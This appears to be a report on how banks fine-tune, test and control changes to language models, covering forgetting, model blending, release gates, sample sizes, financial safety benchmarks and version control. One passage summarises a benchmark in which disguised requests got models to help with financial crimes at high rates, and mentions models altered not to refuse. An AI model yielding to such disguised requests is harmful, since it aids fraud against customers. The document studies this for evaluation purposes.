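LaLoRA regained four points of general accuracy with almost no loss in mathematics, while the plain penalty regained slightly more but lost a quarter of the mathematics score. The smaller differences in mathematics are within the variation between runs. Sliwa and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 1,000,000 and acknowledge that finding a good one takes tuning. A validator can't interpret a λ of 1,000 until somebody has measured its effect on the particular model.

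A firm could instead adjust LoRA's rank, which seems a more natural control, but training may not make equal use of all the directions that the rank allows. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) measured an update's effective rank, which is high when the update spreads its changes evenly over many directions. With a configured rank of 896, a small Qwen model's updates had an average effective rank of only 361. The ratio of effective to configured rank fell as the configured rank rose, so doubling the configured rank doesn't double the capacity to learn or to forget.

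Several methods in Sawada and Goyal's comparison forgot little mainly because they learned little. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Three very restrictive methods had a perplexity of about 13 on Wikipedia text, compared with 19.6 for ordinary LoRA, but between 9.7 and 11.5 on the training material, compared with 4.77 for LoRA. Adding a reward for spreading LoRA's changes more evenly improved both of its figures, to 14.65 and 4.53, so a poor trade-off may come from the training method rather than from a conflict between old and new skills.

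### Blending whole models

The survey *Model Merging* (2026) describes blending an adapted model with its base to recover lost skills as common but less systematically studied than other uses of merging. Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran the main financial test in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*. They blended Llama 3 8B with a publicly available version that others had trained on financial text, using a simple method called task arithmetic and nine values of λ between 0.1 and 0.9.

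The best blend, at λ = 0.7, averaged 36.50 across 18 financial tasks, compared with 35.89 for the financial model and 24.88 for the base model. Results depended heavily on λ. A method called TIES, which discards the smallest changes before blending, was less sensitive to its setting, but its best blend scored slightly below the financial model.

Ueda and colleagues tested blending only on financial tasks and acknowledge that they didn't evaluate its effect on general language ability. Their conclusion that it recovers general knowledge lost in training is therefore untested. Their results do show that a bank can undo 30% of this kind of training without losing financial skill.

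Other blends have failed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* tested straight-line and spherical interpolation on three adapted models, each with seven billion weights. For two models, mixing in even a little of the base model lowered performance, severely in one case. The third improved slightly overall. The suggested explanation is that these models had moved unusually far from their bases, which would fit the example of the two multiplied weights.

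Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters found almost the opposite. They first tried LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training. Each reduced forgetting but weakened learning of the new field by about as much. They then trained harder, on up to 200 billion tokens, and blended the result with the earlier model, giving the newly trained model the smaller share. After the same further training, the blended models were better than the cautiously trained ones in both the specialist fields and general ability.

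That further training may explain part of the disagreement, since it could repair damage from blending, and *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* tested its blends without it. Copying it would also be a large effort for a bank. Thomson Reuters put the final training run at under $450,000 but total development at about $40 million.

Its finished large model averaged 78.5% across all tests, up from 73.0% for the Qwen model it was built from. Chen and colleagues describe forgetting as almost eliminated, but the model's coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, and its score on an adversarial safety test fell from 95.9% to 93.4%.

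### Keeping two models instead of blending them

A firm can also use a LoRA update for some requests and not for others. A bank could switch it on to classify headlines and off to answer customers. Customers would then get the base model with all its general ability, so the bank would not have to choose a trade-off for their requests.

This works less well when one request needs both sets of skills. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate the nutrients in meals described in English. When a description was in another language, the base models answered in that language 77.3% of the time, but the trained models did so only 1.9% of the time.

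The proposed remedy is to let the trained model answer first, then give its reply to the base model, which writes the final answer. This raised the figure to 73.7%. Across 19 pairs of models for mathematics, coding and nutrition, the method kept an average of 92.0% of the gains from training and recovered 94.2% of the general ability lost. It needs no access to the weights, but both models must run for every question.

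Tang and colleagues instruct the base model to treat the first reply as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. They didn't test financial tasks, so a bank would need to check whether the base model detects an invented revenue figure or repeats it in better prose.

### Do the older methods give too little control?

The other results don't support the claim by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues that replay, LoRA and penalties offer "little interpretable control" over the trade-off and are therefore unsuitable for regulated firms. Increasing the penalty in LaLoRA increased retention, and a forgetting budget lets a firm choose among training settings. The formula from Bethune and colleagues also predicts forgetting before the main training run, which SPEAR-MM can't do.

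Their specific objections are also too broad. Replay would raise privacy problems if it used customer records, but not if it used public general text. Penalties do need tuning, but so does SPEAR-MM, since someone must choose two proportions for its scores, a share to restore in each group, and a value of t. A validator also learns no more about how the model will answer customers from knowing that 95% of the attention matrices were restored than from knowing that λ was 1,000.

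SPEAR-MM's real advantage is that it can produce many versions of a model from one expensive training run. Simple blending can do the same, as can scaling a stored LoRA update up or down. A firm that has already trained on a large set of documents therefore has good reason to try blending before it trains again.

### Does choosing a setting make behaviour predictable?

A firm can choose among versions whose scores it has measured, but predicting how an untested version will behave is much harder, even at a neighbouring setting. In Capital One's results, moving from Conservative to Balanced raised retention on hard mathematics by 0.6 points, while moving from Balanced to Aggressive raised it by 11.1 points, a jump nobody could have predicted from the first two settings. Retention on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 95.3% in all three.

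Each setting produces a new model with its own errors, so the answer to a customer's question could change from right to wrong even if the score stays the same. Ueda and colleagues, for example, asked a model with mathematical training to calculate a company's revenue growth from $1,114 million to $2,000 million, and it correctly answered 79.5%. After they merged it with a financial model, the new model adjusted the earlier revenue figure for no good reason and answered 0.81%, although the merger had improved the average score.

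Trying many settings also makes the best-scoring one look better than it is. If nine versions were equally good and each test score had a random error of about one point, the highest score would exceed their true score by about 1.5 points on average. SPEAR-MM's automatic search has this weakness because it chooses settings partly by their scores on the same public benchmarks that are then used to evaluate it.

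A bank can use benchmarks to reject bad settings, but it still has to validate the version it picks as it would any new model. Capital One can make and score another blend in 1.5 GPU-hours. A validator would need 50 hours to read 1,000 of that blend's answers at three minutes each. The bank could therefore create new versions much faster than it could learn how they treat customers.

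## How can a firm test that an adapted model has not got worse?

A bank that can make a new version of its model in an afternoon needs a release gate, a fixed set of test results that each version must reach before customers may use it. Supervisors mostly let firms choose the tests and the required results.

### A release gate in working order

Suppose a bank wants to replace its assistant for personal loan questions with a candidate trained further on new product documents. The bank first writes down the permitted use, which is that the assistant may explain fees, payment dates and early repayment, and must pass everything else to staff. The bank needs this statement to decide which abilities the candidate has to keep.

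The bank then freezes a test set. Staff collect real customer questions, add rare ones where a mistake could do serious harm, and agree on what a correct answer must contain. They keep the file away from the developers so that none of it ends up in the training data, as some of the source filings did in the FinVector study. When a product changes, the bank updates the affected questions, gives the set a new version number and reruns the older models on it.

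The base model, the version now in use and the candidate all answer the same questions under the same settings. Comparing the candidate with the current version shows the changes customers would notice. Comparing it with the base model helps the bank detect slow decline in general abilities. If a bank accepts a loss of one point at each update and compares each version only with the one before, the score can fall five points over five updates without any test being failed.

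The bank sets the largest acceptable drop in each ability before anyone sees the test results. The limits below are invented examples.

| Ability | What counts as a failure | Largest acceptable rise in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and payment dates | A wrong amount or date | 1 point |
| Required disclosures | A missing disclosure | 0.5 points |
| Keeping to the source | A figure the documents don't contain | 0.5 points |
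| Refusing to help with fraud | Usable help | 0.5 points |
| Serving harmless requests | An unnecessary refusal | 1 point |
| Answering in Chinese | A wrong answer, or one in English | 2 points |

A gain in one row can't make up for too large a loss in another. The bank also decides in advance what to do if the candidate breaks a limit, such as keeping the current version in service.

Finally, people who did not build the candidate model read the failed answers, preferably without knowing which version wrote them. They judge whether each answer would mislead a customer. They also check for scoring errors, since a mismatched apostrophe can make the scorer count refusals as compliance.

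### Right before, wrong now

Suppose the current version answers 8,800 of 10,000 test questions correctly and the candidate answers 8,950. Accuracy has risen from 88.0% to 89.5%. But the candidate may have corrected 600 old errors and made 450 new ones. Each new error is a negative flip, an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse, and

change in accuracy = positive flips − negative flips = 6.0% − 4.5% = 1.5 points

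The change in average accuracy shows only the difference between the number of positive flips (wrong answers that became right) and negative flips (right answers that became wrong). If 300 of the 450 negative flips concern early repayment, and the test set has 600 questions on that subject, the adapted model now gets at least half of those questions wrong.

Bansal and colleagues described this problem in 2019, in experiments where people made decisions with an AI adviser. An update that made the adviser more accurate could make the team perform worse, because people kept trusting it in cases it used to get right. Yan and colleagues at Amazon used the term "negative flip" in 2021 for image classifiers. They trained the new classifier to imitate the old one most closely on the images the old one had got right. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple extended the idea to language models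 with MUSCLE, a method that trains a small adapter to be compatible with the previous version. It cut negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Keeping a new model close to the old one can limit how much it improves, so a firm may have to accept some flips.

Some answers flip from right to wrong only because a model's output varies between runs. A bank can measure this variation by running the current version twice. If 1.5% of answers flip from right to wrong between the two runs, only about three percentage points of the candidate's 4.5% flip rate need another explanation.

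Averages over repeated runs can also hide serious failures. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) gives the example of twenty generated narratives, of which nineteen read well and one omits a required counterparty. The article recommends reporting worst cases and how often results break a limit. It treats more extreme failures as a deterioration even if the average is stable.

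In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025) suggest a way to find weak spots that nobody thought to list. A program groups the test questions by meaning, and validators measure performance in each group. This could reveal the early-repayment problem even if the bank had never made early repayment a category. They also recommend putting synonyms or spelling mistakes into inputs to see whether the answer changes.

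For decisions, a bank can compare how often each version reaches each outcome. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, run the same prompt many times, group the answers by meaning and calculate the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of runs that end in outcome i under two conditions. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use this distance mainly to study prompt changes, but it works equally well for comparing two versions of a model. If the current version approves a loan case in 90% of runs, refers it to staff in 8% and refuses it in 2%, and the candidate's figures are 84%, 8% and 8%, the distance is 6%. The distance doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also warn that rare outcomes may never appear in the sample.

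### How many cases does it take?

In the hypothetical update to a hardship assistant, missing disclosures rose from 0.5% to 1.5% of conversations. To detect a change from a failure rate p₁ to p₂, a bank needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

cases for each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change of this size. For 0.5% and 1.5%, n is about 1,550. At three minutes an answer, reading the output of both versions would take about 155 hours.

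Testing both versions on the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. About 800 are enough if the adapted model fails every question the old version failed and some new ones, because only questions on which the two versions' results differ provide evidence of a change. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, using the same questions barely reduces the number needed.

The failure must also be possible in the cases tested. A sample of 1,550 ordinary loan conversations might include only a few dozen customers in hardship, so it would provide very little evidence about hardship disclosures.

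### Why "no significant difference" isn't "no loss"

Suppose a bank tests only 200 cases and finds one missing disclosure with the current version and three with the candidate. A standard test shows no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 1.5 percentage points better to nearly four worse. That range is too wide to show whether the candidate is worse, so it would be a mistake to record the result as a pass.

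A gate that asks only for "no significant difference" also rewards small tests. With ten questions, almost any candidate would pass.

Drug trials have a remedy for this, called a non-inferiority margin. The bank chooses the largest loss it would accept, δ, before the test. The candidate passes only if the data make a loss that large unlikely:

(failure rate of candidate − failure rate of current version) + 1.645 × SE < δ

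SE is the standard error of the difference, which shrinks as the number of cases grows. A small test now makes the candidate less likely to pass, because a large SE increases the left side.

If both versions really fail in 0.5% of cases, a test with a margin of one percentage point needs about 620 cases per version to give the candidate an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of half a point, it needs about 2,460. A bank should set the margin according to the harm it would accept and then work out the number of cases, even though a wider margin is tempting because it needs fewer. In the hardship example, a rise of one point in missing disclosures affected 6,000 customers a year.

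The more limits a candidate must meet, the more likely a harmless one is to fail. If a harmless candidate has an 80% chance of meeting each of the six limits in the table, and the results are independent, it has only a 26% chance of meeting all six (0.8⁶). To raise the overall chance to 80%, the bank needs about 96% for each limit, which takes nearly twice as many cases. The bank therefore has good reason to set strict limits only for abilities whose loss would hurt customers, and to treat results for the rest as information.

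### The best of twenty

Choosing the best-scoring of many versions can even carry a worse model through the gate. Suppose developers make 20 and submit the one with the best score on 500 questions. Suppose also that all 20 have a true accuracy of 86%, two points worse than the current version's 88%. Chance alone gives each score a typical error of

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 500) ≈ 1.55 points

The highest of 20 independent scores exceeds the true value by 1.87 times this error on average. The highest-scoring version therefore scores about 88.9% and seems almost one percentage point better than the version it would replace.

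The effect is smaller when all the candidates answer the same questions, since an easy set helps all of them, but it remains because chance still affects each candidate's score differently. To address this, a firm can choose the winner on one set of questions and put only that version through the gate, using questions that played no part in the choice. The headline study by Ashkboos and colleagues would have been more convincing with such a second test.

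Even a locked test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a candidate model fails, the developers adjust it and try again, and after ten attempts they have in effect used the test set to choose among ten versions. A bank can record each attempt and replace the questions after a few attempts.

### Public test sets for finance

Writing thousands of test questions is expensive, so a bank may want to use an existing set. The broadest financial one is *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Yu and Gorlla used to check their model before and after training. Its 15,680 items, many adapted from older collections, cover truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency and the ability to draw new conclusions from company reports. In one part, the researchers deleted the figures needed to answer a question, so a good model should decline. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the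 basic harmful requests and the privacy questions.

The team tested eleven models, all now old. The models answered between 18% and 39% of the questions whose figures were missing. None disclosed an ownership interest in more than about 14% of cases. All three models with financial training did badly on privacy, which the team attributes to a loss of ability during fine-tuning. But the team didn't test the Qwen and Llama models those three were built from, so the weakness may have been there before fine-tuning. Running the base model on the same items would show whether it was.

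*FINSAFETYBENCH* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse to help with financial misconduct. It has 1,881 requests, each in Chinese and English. Court judgments and mock exams for financial analysts supplied 1,201 of them, and the rest came from older public sets. The team used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to turn the court and exam cases into requests, which finance students then checked. The team kept only requests that an older Qwen model consistently refused. This ensures that the requests are clearly harmful, but it removes the borderline ones on which a slightly weakened model would probably fail first.

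Five general models almost never complied with the plain requests, while XuanYuan, a financial model, complied more often. When Hou and colleagues disguised the requests, the average success rate for financial crimes in English ranged from 32% against an 8B Llama model to 94% against a Mistral model. Their figures show that three of the six models were more vulnerable in Chinese and three in English, although they conclude that models are more vulnerable in Chinese. A bank that serves customers in both languages can't predict from this which language its model will be more vulnerable in.

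FinGuard-Bench tests a different skill, recognising breaches of financial rules. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built the benchmark from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents. A large Qwen model wrote questions from these, and various models, including some modified not to refuse, wrote answers. Three financial experts then labelled 1,020 question-and-answer pairs. They initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels.

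The best general model reached an F1 score of 78.7 on questions and 64.1 on answers. An 8B model that the team trained for the task reached 90.2 and 85.4, though it had the advantage of nearly 500,000 training examples from the same process as the test. The question scores are also less impressive than they look, because 72.9% of the questions are violations. If F1 treats violations as the target, as is usual, a program that labelled everything a violation would score about 84 on questions, but only 47 on answers.

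Only about 30 of the 1,020 pairs combine a harmless question with an answer that breaks the rules, which is probably the most relevant failure for a bank's ordinary customers.

None of these sets covers a particular bank's fees or procedures, and FinGuard-Bench reflects Chinese rules. Public questions can also end up in training data. Hu and colleagues suspect this is why Fin-R1, a financial model, did best at choosing the better investment in their transparency test. Public sets are useful for an early check, especially of refusals and privacy, but a bank still has to write its own questions to decide whether to release a model.

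### Letting a language model mark the answers

FinTrust and FINSAFETYBENCH both rely on a language model to judge answers. In Hou and colleagues' sample, the judge agreed with people in 93.6% of cases. In FinTrust, GPT-4.1 mini marked its own answers as well as other models', so it may have favoured its own style. Results on FinGuard-Bench suggest that a general model may not be reliable for judging compliance in particular.

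An apparently good judge can still be too inaccurate for rare failures. Suppose it catches 90% of missing disclosures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. For the version that fails in 0.5% of cases, it reports

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 99.5% ≈ 2.4%

The measured failure rate for the version that fails in 1.5% of cases is about 3.3%. The true failure rate has tripled but the measured rate rises by only about a third, so the bank would need about 5,700 cases per version to detect the change, instead of 1,550.

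People can remove most of this error by reading only the answers that the judge flags, which is about 90 in total if each version gives 1,550 answers. After they reject the false alarms, the measured rates are 0.45% and 1.35%, and about 1,700 cases per version are enough. They also need to read a random sample of the answers that passed, because the candidate may make a new kind of mistake that the judge doesn't recognise.

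Bhattacharyya and colleagues likewise want validators to compare automatic scores with human judgements and measure the size of the errors. Informa Connect recommends a separate validation file for the judge, and new tests whenever the judge changes. If the supplier updates the judge between two releases of the model, the bank should have the same version of the judge mark both releases, or it won't know whether the answers or the marking changed.

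Some automatic checks would miss faults that financial training can cause. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list a method that detects invented facts by asking the model for several answers and looking for disagreement. This assumes that the model invents something different each time. But the model that Li and Liu trained put the invented figure "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries, so its answers could agree on the error and pass the check. Comparing each figure with the source document would catch it.

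### What bank validators say they do

Banks disagree about whether to validate general-purpose models. The trade publication Risk.net canvassed 13 banks for Xiao (2026), *The do-it-all machine*. According to the site's *Risk Management* page, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default, while the others, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided based on the level of risk.

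According to the Risk.net opinion piece *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, many banks avoided the question by classifying Microsoft's Copilot and similar assistants as productivity tools. The head of AI at one large bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, accepts that this is difficult but recommends that banks validate each application before launch, use human review and keep a library of approved prompts. Sharma's proposals draw on tests with confidential results, so outsiders can't judge how well the proposals work.

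The objection makes sense for an office assistant that employees may use for anything, since no test set could cover every use. It is much weaker for an adapted model with a written purpose, because validators only have to show that the model does a defined job within stated limits.

*Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (Gonis, Kalantzaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how the British bank Virgin Money and the consultancy PwC tested general office tools that draft text, summarise documents and emails, and answer questions about documents. They used language models to write test data and mark more than a thousand outputs, alongside specialist reviews. The tests included checks for accuracy, omissions, bias and privacy. They designed the method to meet Britain's SS1/23 principles.

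Gerhard, Gombert and colleagues use Ava, a customer assistant at the German bank Commerzbank, as their case study in *Model validation of a generative-artificial-intelligence-based avatar for customer support in banking*. They combine testing before launch with live monitoring and risk scenarios. They consider systems from outside suppliers riskier because a bank can see less of how those systems work. Informa Connect reports that the study measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. This measure can detect unstable answers but not consistently wrong ones.

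According to a Wells Fargo paper, validators may also run the same prompts in the developers' environment and in the live system to check whether the outputs match.

### Live tests with the British regulator

A frozen test set can't show how customers react to an answer. Britain's FCA lets firms test this under its observation in a programme called AI Live Testing. In September 2025, the FCA (2025) said it planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, with the first to start that October. Its technical partner is Advai, a British company that specialises in automated testing of AI systems.

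The second group began in April 2026. Retail Banker International (2026) lists its eight members as Barclays, Lloyds, UBS, Experian, Aereve, Coadjute, GoCardless and Palindrome. Their projects include investment guidance, credit-score information, payments by AI agents and money-laundering checks. Some of the systems are small language models. The tests involve real customers in a controlled setting.

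The programme's main findings are not yet available. Testing ends this year, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation report in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, firms can use the FCA's October examples of good and poor practice, which also cover governance, accountability and operational resilience. LawFuel advises firms to compare their uses of AI with these examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

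Live tests can reveal problems that no prepared question would, such as customers who misread a correct answer or give up halfway through. But real customers may receive wrong answers during a live test, so a candidate model should pass the gate before the test begins.

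## How should later changes to the model be controlled?

A model passes the release gate with a particular prompt, set of documents and server software. A bank that later changes any of these is running a system it hasn't tested, even if the weights stay the same. Change control is the procedure a firm uses to record, test and approve such changes, and to reverse them if necessary.

### What can change after approval

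The table lists the main parts of a customer assistant and whether the bank can see a change in each.

| Part | Example of a change | If the bank hosts the model | If the bank rents the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on product documents | Visible | Visible only if the supplier announces it |
| LoRA adapter | A new version for loan questions | Visible | Visible if the bank ordered the training |
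| Prompt and tool descriptions | A new sentence about hardship | Visible | Visible, apart from any instructions the supplier adds |
| Retrieved documents | A new fee table | Visible if the bank keeps old copies | Visible if the bank keeps old copies |
| Filters on questions and answers | A stricter block on talk of fraud | Visible | Only the bank's own filters are visible |
| Serving software and chips | An upgrade of the server program | Visible | Usually hidden |

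Calling a change "visible" means only that someone at the bank could find out about it. For example, a marketing team that replaces a fee leaflet may not know that the assistant retrieves passages from it.

A bank that hosts its model can check the weights for changes by computing a hash, a short code derived from the whole file. Altering even one of eight billion numbers will practically always produce a different hash. A bank that rents its model has no file to check, but it can ask the model the same questions every night and count the answers in which a decision or an amount differs from the stored one.

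Suppose the bank asks 500 questions each night, and 2% of the answers, or ten on average, normally differ. An alarm triggered by 20 or more differing answers would go off by chance about once a year. If a change by the supplier raised the share to 5%, the alarm would have about an 87% chance of going off on the first night. Staff would still have to find out whether the answers had become better or worse.

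The assistant's error rate can also change when none of these parts does, for instance when a rise in interest rates leads customers to ask different questions. *Change Control for AI*, a blog post by the software vendor Kovrr, separates changes made by a firm, changes made by its supplier and changes that arise through use. Kovrr thinks existing procedures handle a firm's own changes adequately, but they didn't at Equifax, one of the largest American credit bureaus.

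### Equifax's wrong credit scores

The CFPB's *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) found that on 17 March 2022 Equifax changed code on the server that runs its credit-scoring models. Some inputs to a score depend on the date, and the new code calculated them from a fixed date instead of the current one. The scoring formulas were unchanged but received wrong inputs. Equifax sold the resulting scores to lenders until 8 April.

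Equifax counted more than 600,000 people whose scores were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were too low by 25 points or more. The CFPB concluded that lenders may have offered thousands of people worse terms. It treated the error as an unfair practice because Equifax had put "test code" into a live system.

The CFPB ordered Equifax to review any system change that it could reasonably expect to have a material effect on consumers' files or reports, and to monitor the results of all its changes. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings. Its $15 million penalty covered both the coding error and its handling of consumers' disputes. Equifax has since agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over the scores. ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026) reports that the error may have affected about four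 million people and that a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in August.

No language model was involved, but a bank could make the same mistake by changing the code that puts a customer's balance or today's date into an assistant's prompt. Validators who tested only the model would miss the mistake.

### Upstart's choice of speed

The lender Upstart used AI to decide on and price personal loans. The CFPB had given it a "no-action letter", a promise not to bring fair-lending cases over the model while the letter was in force. In return, Upstart had to report significant changes before making them. On 13 April 2022 it gave notice that it would add many new variables, and the CFPB asked for more time to review them.

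Upstart gave up its no-action letter instead, and the CFPB ended it eight weeks after the notice. Upstart's reason, quoted in Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022), was that credit markets were changing fast and it expected to make more urgent revisions. The CFPB agreed that a proper review would prevent quick decisions about the model, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The agency also stressed that it had never endorsed the model or done the analysis needed to decide whether the model was lawful.

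Upstart broke no rule by leaving, and fair-lending law still applied to it. The CFPB's account contains no evidence that the new variables harmed borrowers. Speed may not have been Upstart's only reason for leaving, since the letter had already lost some of its value. A month earlier, according to Banking Dive, the CFPB had called its no-action programme ineffective. Still, the case suggests that a firm may avoid a voluntary review if it can't tell how long the review will take. A bank's developers could likewise avoid a slow internal committee, for example by describing a retrained model as a minor update.

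### Recording every version

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), a non-profit industry group, gives banks detailed public guidance on model versions in *AI Model Version Pinning*. Pinning means using one fixed version of a model until the firm has tested and approved another. FINOS asks firms to keep an inventory of the version each application uses, audit live systems against that inventory, and log which version produced each decision.

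A useful record of an adapted model would give the name of the base model, the fingerprint of the weights, the versions of the adapter, prompt, documents and filters, the server software and its settings, the test results and the person who approved the release. The bank can give this combination one release number and store that number with every answer. If a customer complains eight months later, staff can then identify which system gave the answer.

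Giving the whole combination one version number also prevents the common mistake of assuming that separately approved parts will work together. Six parts with three versions each can form 729 combinations (3⁶), and some may not work well. For example, a prompt written for the old adapter may work badly with the new one.

### Matching the tests to the change

A bank can't run every test each time someone corrects a leaflet, but it can sort changes into classes and decide beforehand what each class needs. The classes below are an invented example.

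| Change | Example | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Document | New fee table | Questions about those fees, and a search for the old amounts |
| Prompt or filter | New instruction on hardship | The abilities it concerns, plus refusals and harmless requests |
| Serving software, chips or surrounding code | Upgrade of the server program | The old and new systems on the same questions, comparing decisions and amounts |
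| Adapter or weights | Retraining on new products | The whole release gate |
| Base model or purpose | Moving from Llama to Qwen | Full validation, with new test questions where needed |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its class, so it is safer to classify it by what it could affect. Tripathy and Buckmann made a model biased with a tiny LoRA update, and Khatchadourian altered some verdicts just by changing the layout of the data. Equifax's change may have looked like routine technical work.

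Controls should also depend on how the model is used. KPMG's *How AI is changing model risk management* recommends keeping the heaviest controls for high-impact decisions. A retrained headline classifier that only sorts news for analysts could be released without most of the tests that a hardship assistant needs.

### Running the new version beside the old

Test questions written in March may not resemble what customers ask in June. Shadow running tests the candidate model on current requests. The bank sends it a copy of each live request and stores its answer without showing it to the customer. Staff then compare the stored answers with those of the model in use.

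Staff can concentrate on the requests where the two versions of the model disagree. If the versions give a different decision or amount for 3% of 10,000 requests, there are 300 pairs of answers to read. At three minutes an answer, this takes 30 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for reading every pair. Staff should also read a random sample of the remaining pairs, because errors that both versions make will not show up as disagreements.

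Equifax compared scores afterwards to count the people the error affected. The same comparison before release might have exposed it, depending on which date the faulty code used. If that date was close to the release date, the old and new scores would have been almost identical at first and diverged later. A short comparison can miss such a fault, which is one reason to keep monitoring after release.

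Shadow running is less useful for long conversations, because the customer's second message responds to the old version's first answer, not the candidate's. When the model is an agent, the bank must also stop the candidate from taking real actions, or both versions could pay the same customer.

### Gradual release and rollback

The next step is a canary release, in which the candidate answers a small share of customers. FINOS recommends this, along with blue/green deployment, in which the firm keeps two complete systems running and can switch customers from one to the other. *Statement 36*, from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, similarly advises public agencies to check that a new version is stable before sending it any requests.

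The hypothetical assistant has 50,000 hardship conversations a month and omits a required disclosure in 0.5% of them. In this example, the bank gives the candidate 5% of those conversations, or 2,500 a month. The bank should expect about 12 or 13 omissions if the candidate is no worse, and 37 or 38 if its true rate is 1.5%. A rule to return to the old version at 22 omissions would stop a candidate that is no worse about 1% of the time and would almost always stop the worse one. With the worse candidate, about 25 extra customers would miss the disclosure in that month, compared with 500 after a full release.

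This works only if someone counts the omissions. Reading all 2,500 conversations would take 125 hours, so a bank might use software to pick out the suspicious ones. Checking the limit every day also raises the chance of a false alarm, unless the bank makes the daily limits stricter.

FINOS wants firms to test their plan for rollback, or returning to the earlier version, before they need it. The bank has to keep the old version and its prompt installed. A LoRA adapter is easy to swap if it is stored separately, but if the bank has merged it into the model's weights, it needs the old weights file. The old version should usually work with current documents, because otherwise rollback will also restore outdated information, such as last year's fees.

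Rollback also leaves earlier mistakes in place. In March 2022 Equifax made another coding error, which duplicated entries for disputed debts in 46,400 consumer files. The CFPB found that Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. A bank that logged release numbers could at least identify the customers who received answers from the faulty version and write to them.

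### Approving a range of changes in advance

A bank that retrains its assistant every month can approve a range of changes in advance if it doesn't want a committee to discuss each round. The EU's AI Act similarly allows providers to plan certain changes at the first assessment. The bank's approval might cover retraining the same base model on the same types of document, with a LoRA step no larger than before, as long as every result stays within the release gate's limits. Any other change would go to the committee.

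Limiting only the training settings would not be enough, because an ability can change sharply between neighbouring settings, as it did at Capital One. The approved range therefore has to cover measured results as well as settings. Approval should also expire, perhaps after six rounds or a year, so that many small changes don't add up to a model that nobody has fully validated.

### The framework released with the US Treasury

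In February 2026 a public-private group led by the U.S. Treasury finished a much broader guide, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the department announced in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. The framework is voluntary and has 230 controls (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026). Some of these concern suppliers, and under them a firm should have a process for evaluating outside AI technology before choosing it, then monitor the risks and whether the supplier keeps to the contract.

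The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes the framework. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), 21 controls apply to firms that barely use AI, and all 230 apply to those that use it throughout the business. KPMG associates internally developed models with the latter level of use, so a bank that trains its own may need to consider all 230. Each control comes with five worked examples and four examples of evidence a firm could keep.

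Neither summary describes a control specifically for model versions. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a law firm's interpretation of the framework, comes closer than the other. It lists documented development, independent validation and monitoring for drift among the framework's aims, and says that implementing them requires version control for datasets. The framework also builds on a general one from NIST, the US standards agency, which includes change management in its plans for monitoring a system after launch. A bank could use the Treasury-linked framework to assign responsibilities and decide what evidence to keep, but FINOS gives more help with managing model versions.

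Nubank keeps separate versions of its prompts and procedures, but there is little other public evidence of how banks control changes. Banking Dive lists Capital One, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley among FINOS's members, but membership doesn't show that a bank follows FINOS's guidance. No bank appears to have published how often it has rolled back a language model or how long it takes to approve an update.

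### When the supplier makes the change

A supplier can change a hosted model without changing its name. For example, "gpt-4o" pointed to whichever version OpenAI had chosen at the time, while "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" referred to one fixed version. FINOS advises banks to seek contracts that give them the right to choose a fixed version, notes on what has changed, early warning of new versions and retirements, and ideally somewhere to test new versions. It adds that suppliers should not force updates on live systems. A large bank may get these terms, but a small one will often have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

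Providers eventually retire fixed versions. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. In an earlier example, reading two versions' answers to test for one rare failure took about 155 hours. Six such tests would take about 930 hours, enough to occupy nearly three full-time people for the whole 60 days. A bank that starts looking for a replacement only when the notice arrives may have to rush its tests or interrupt the service.

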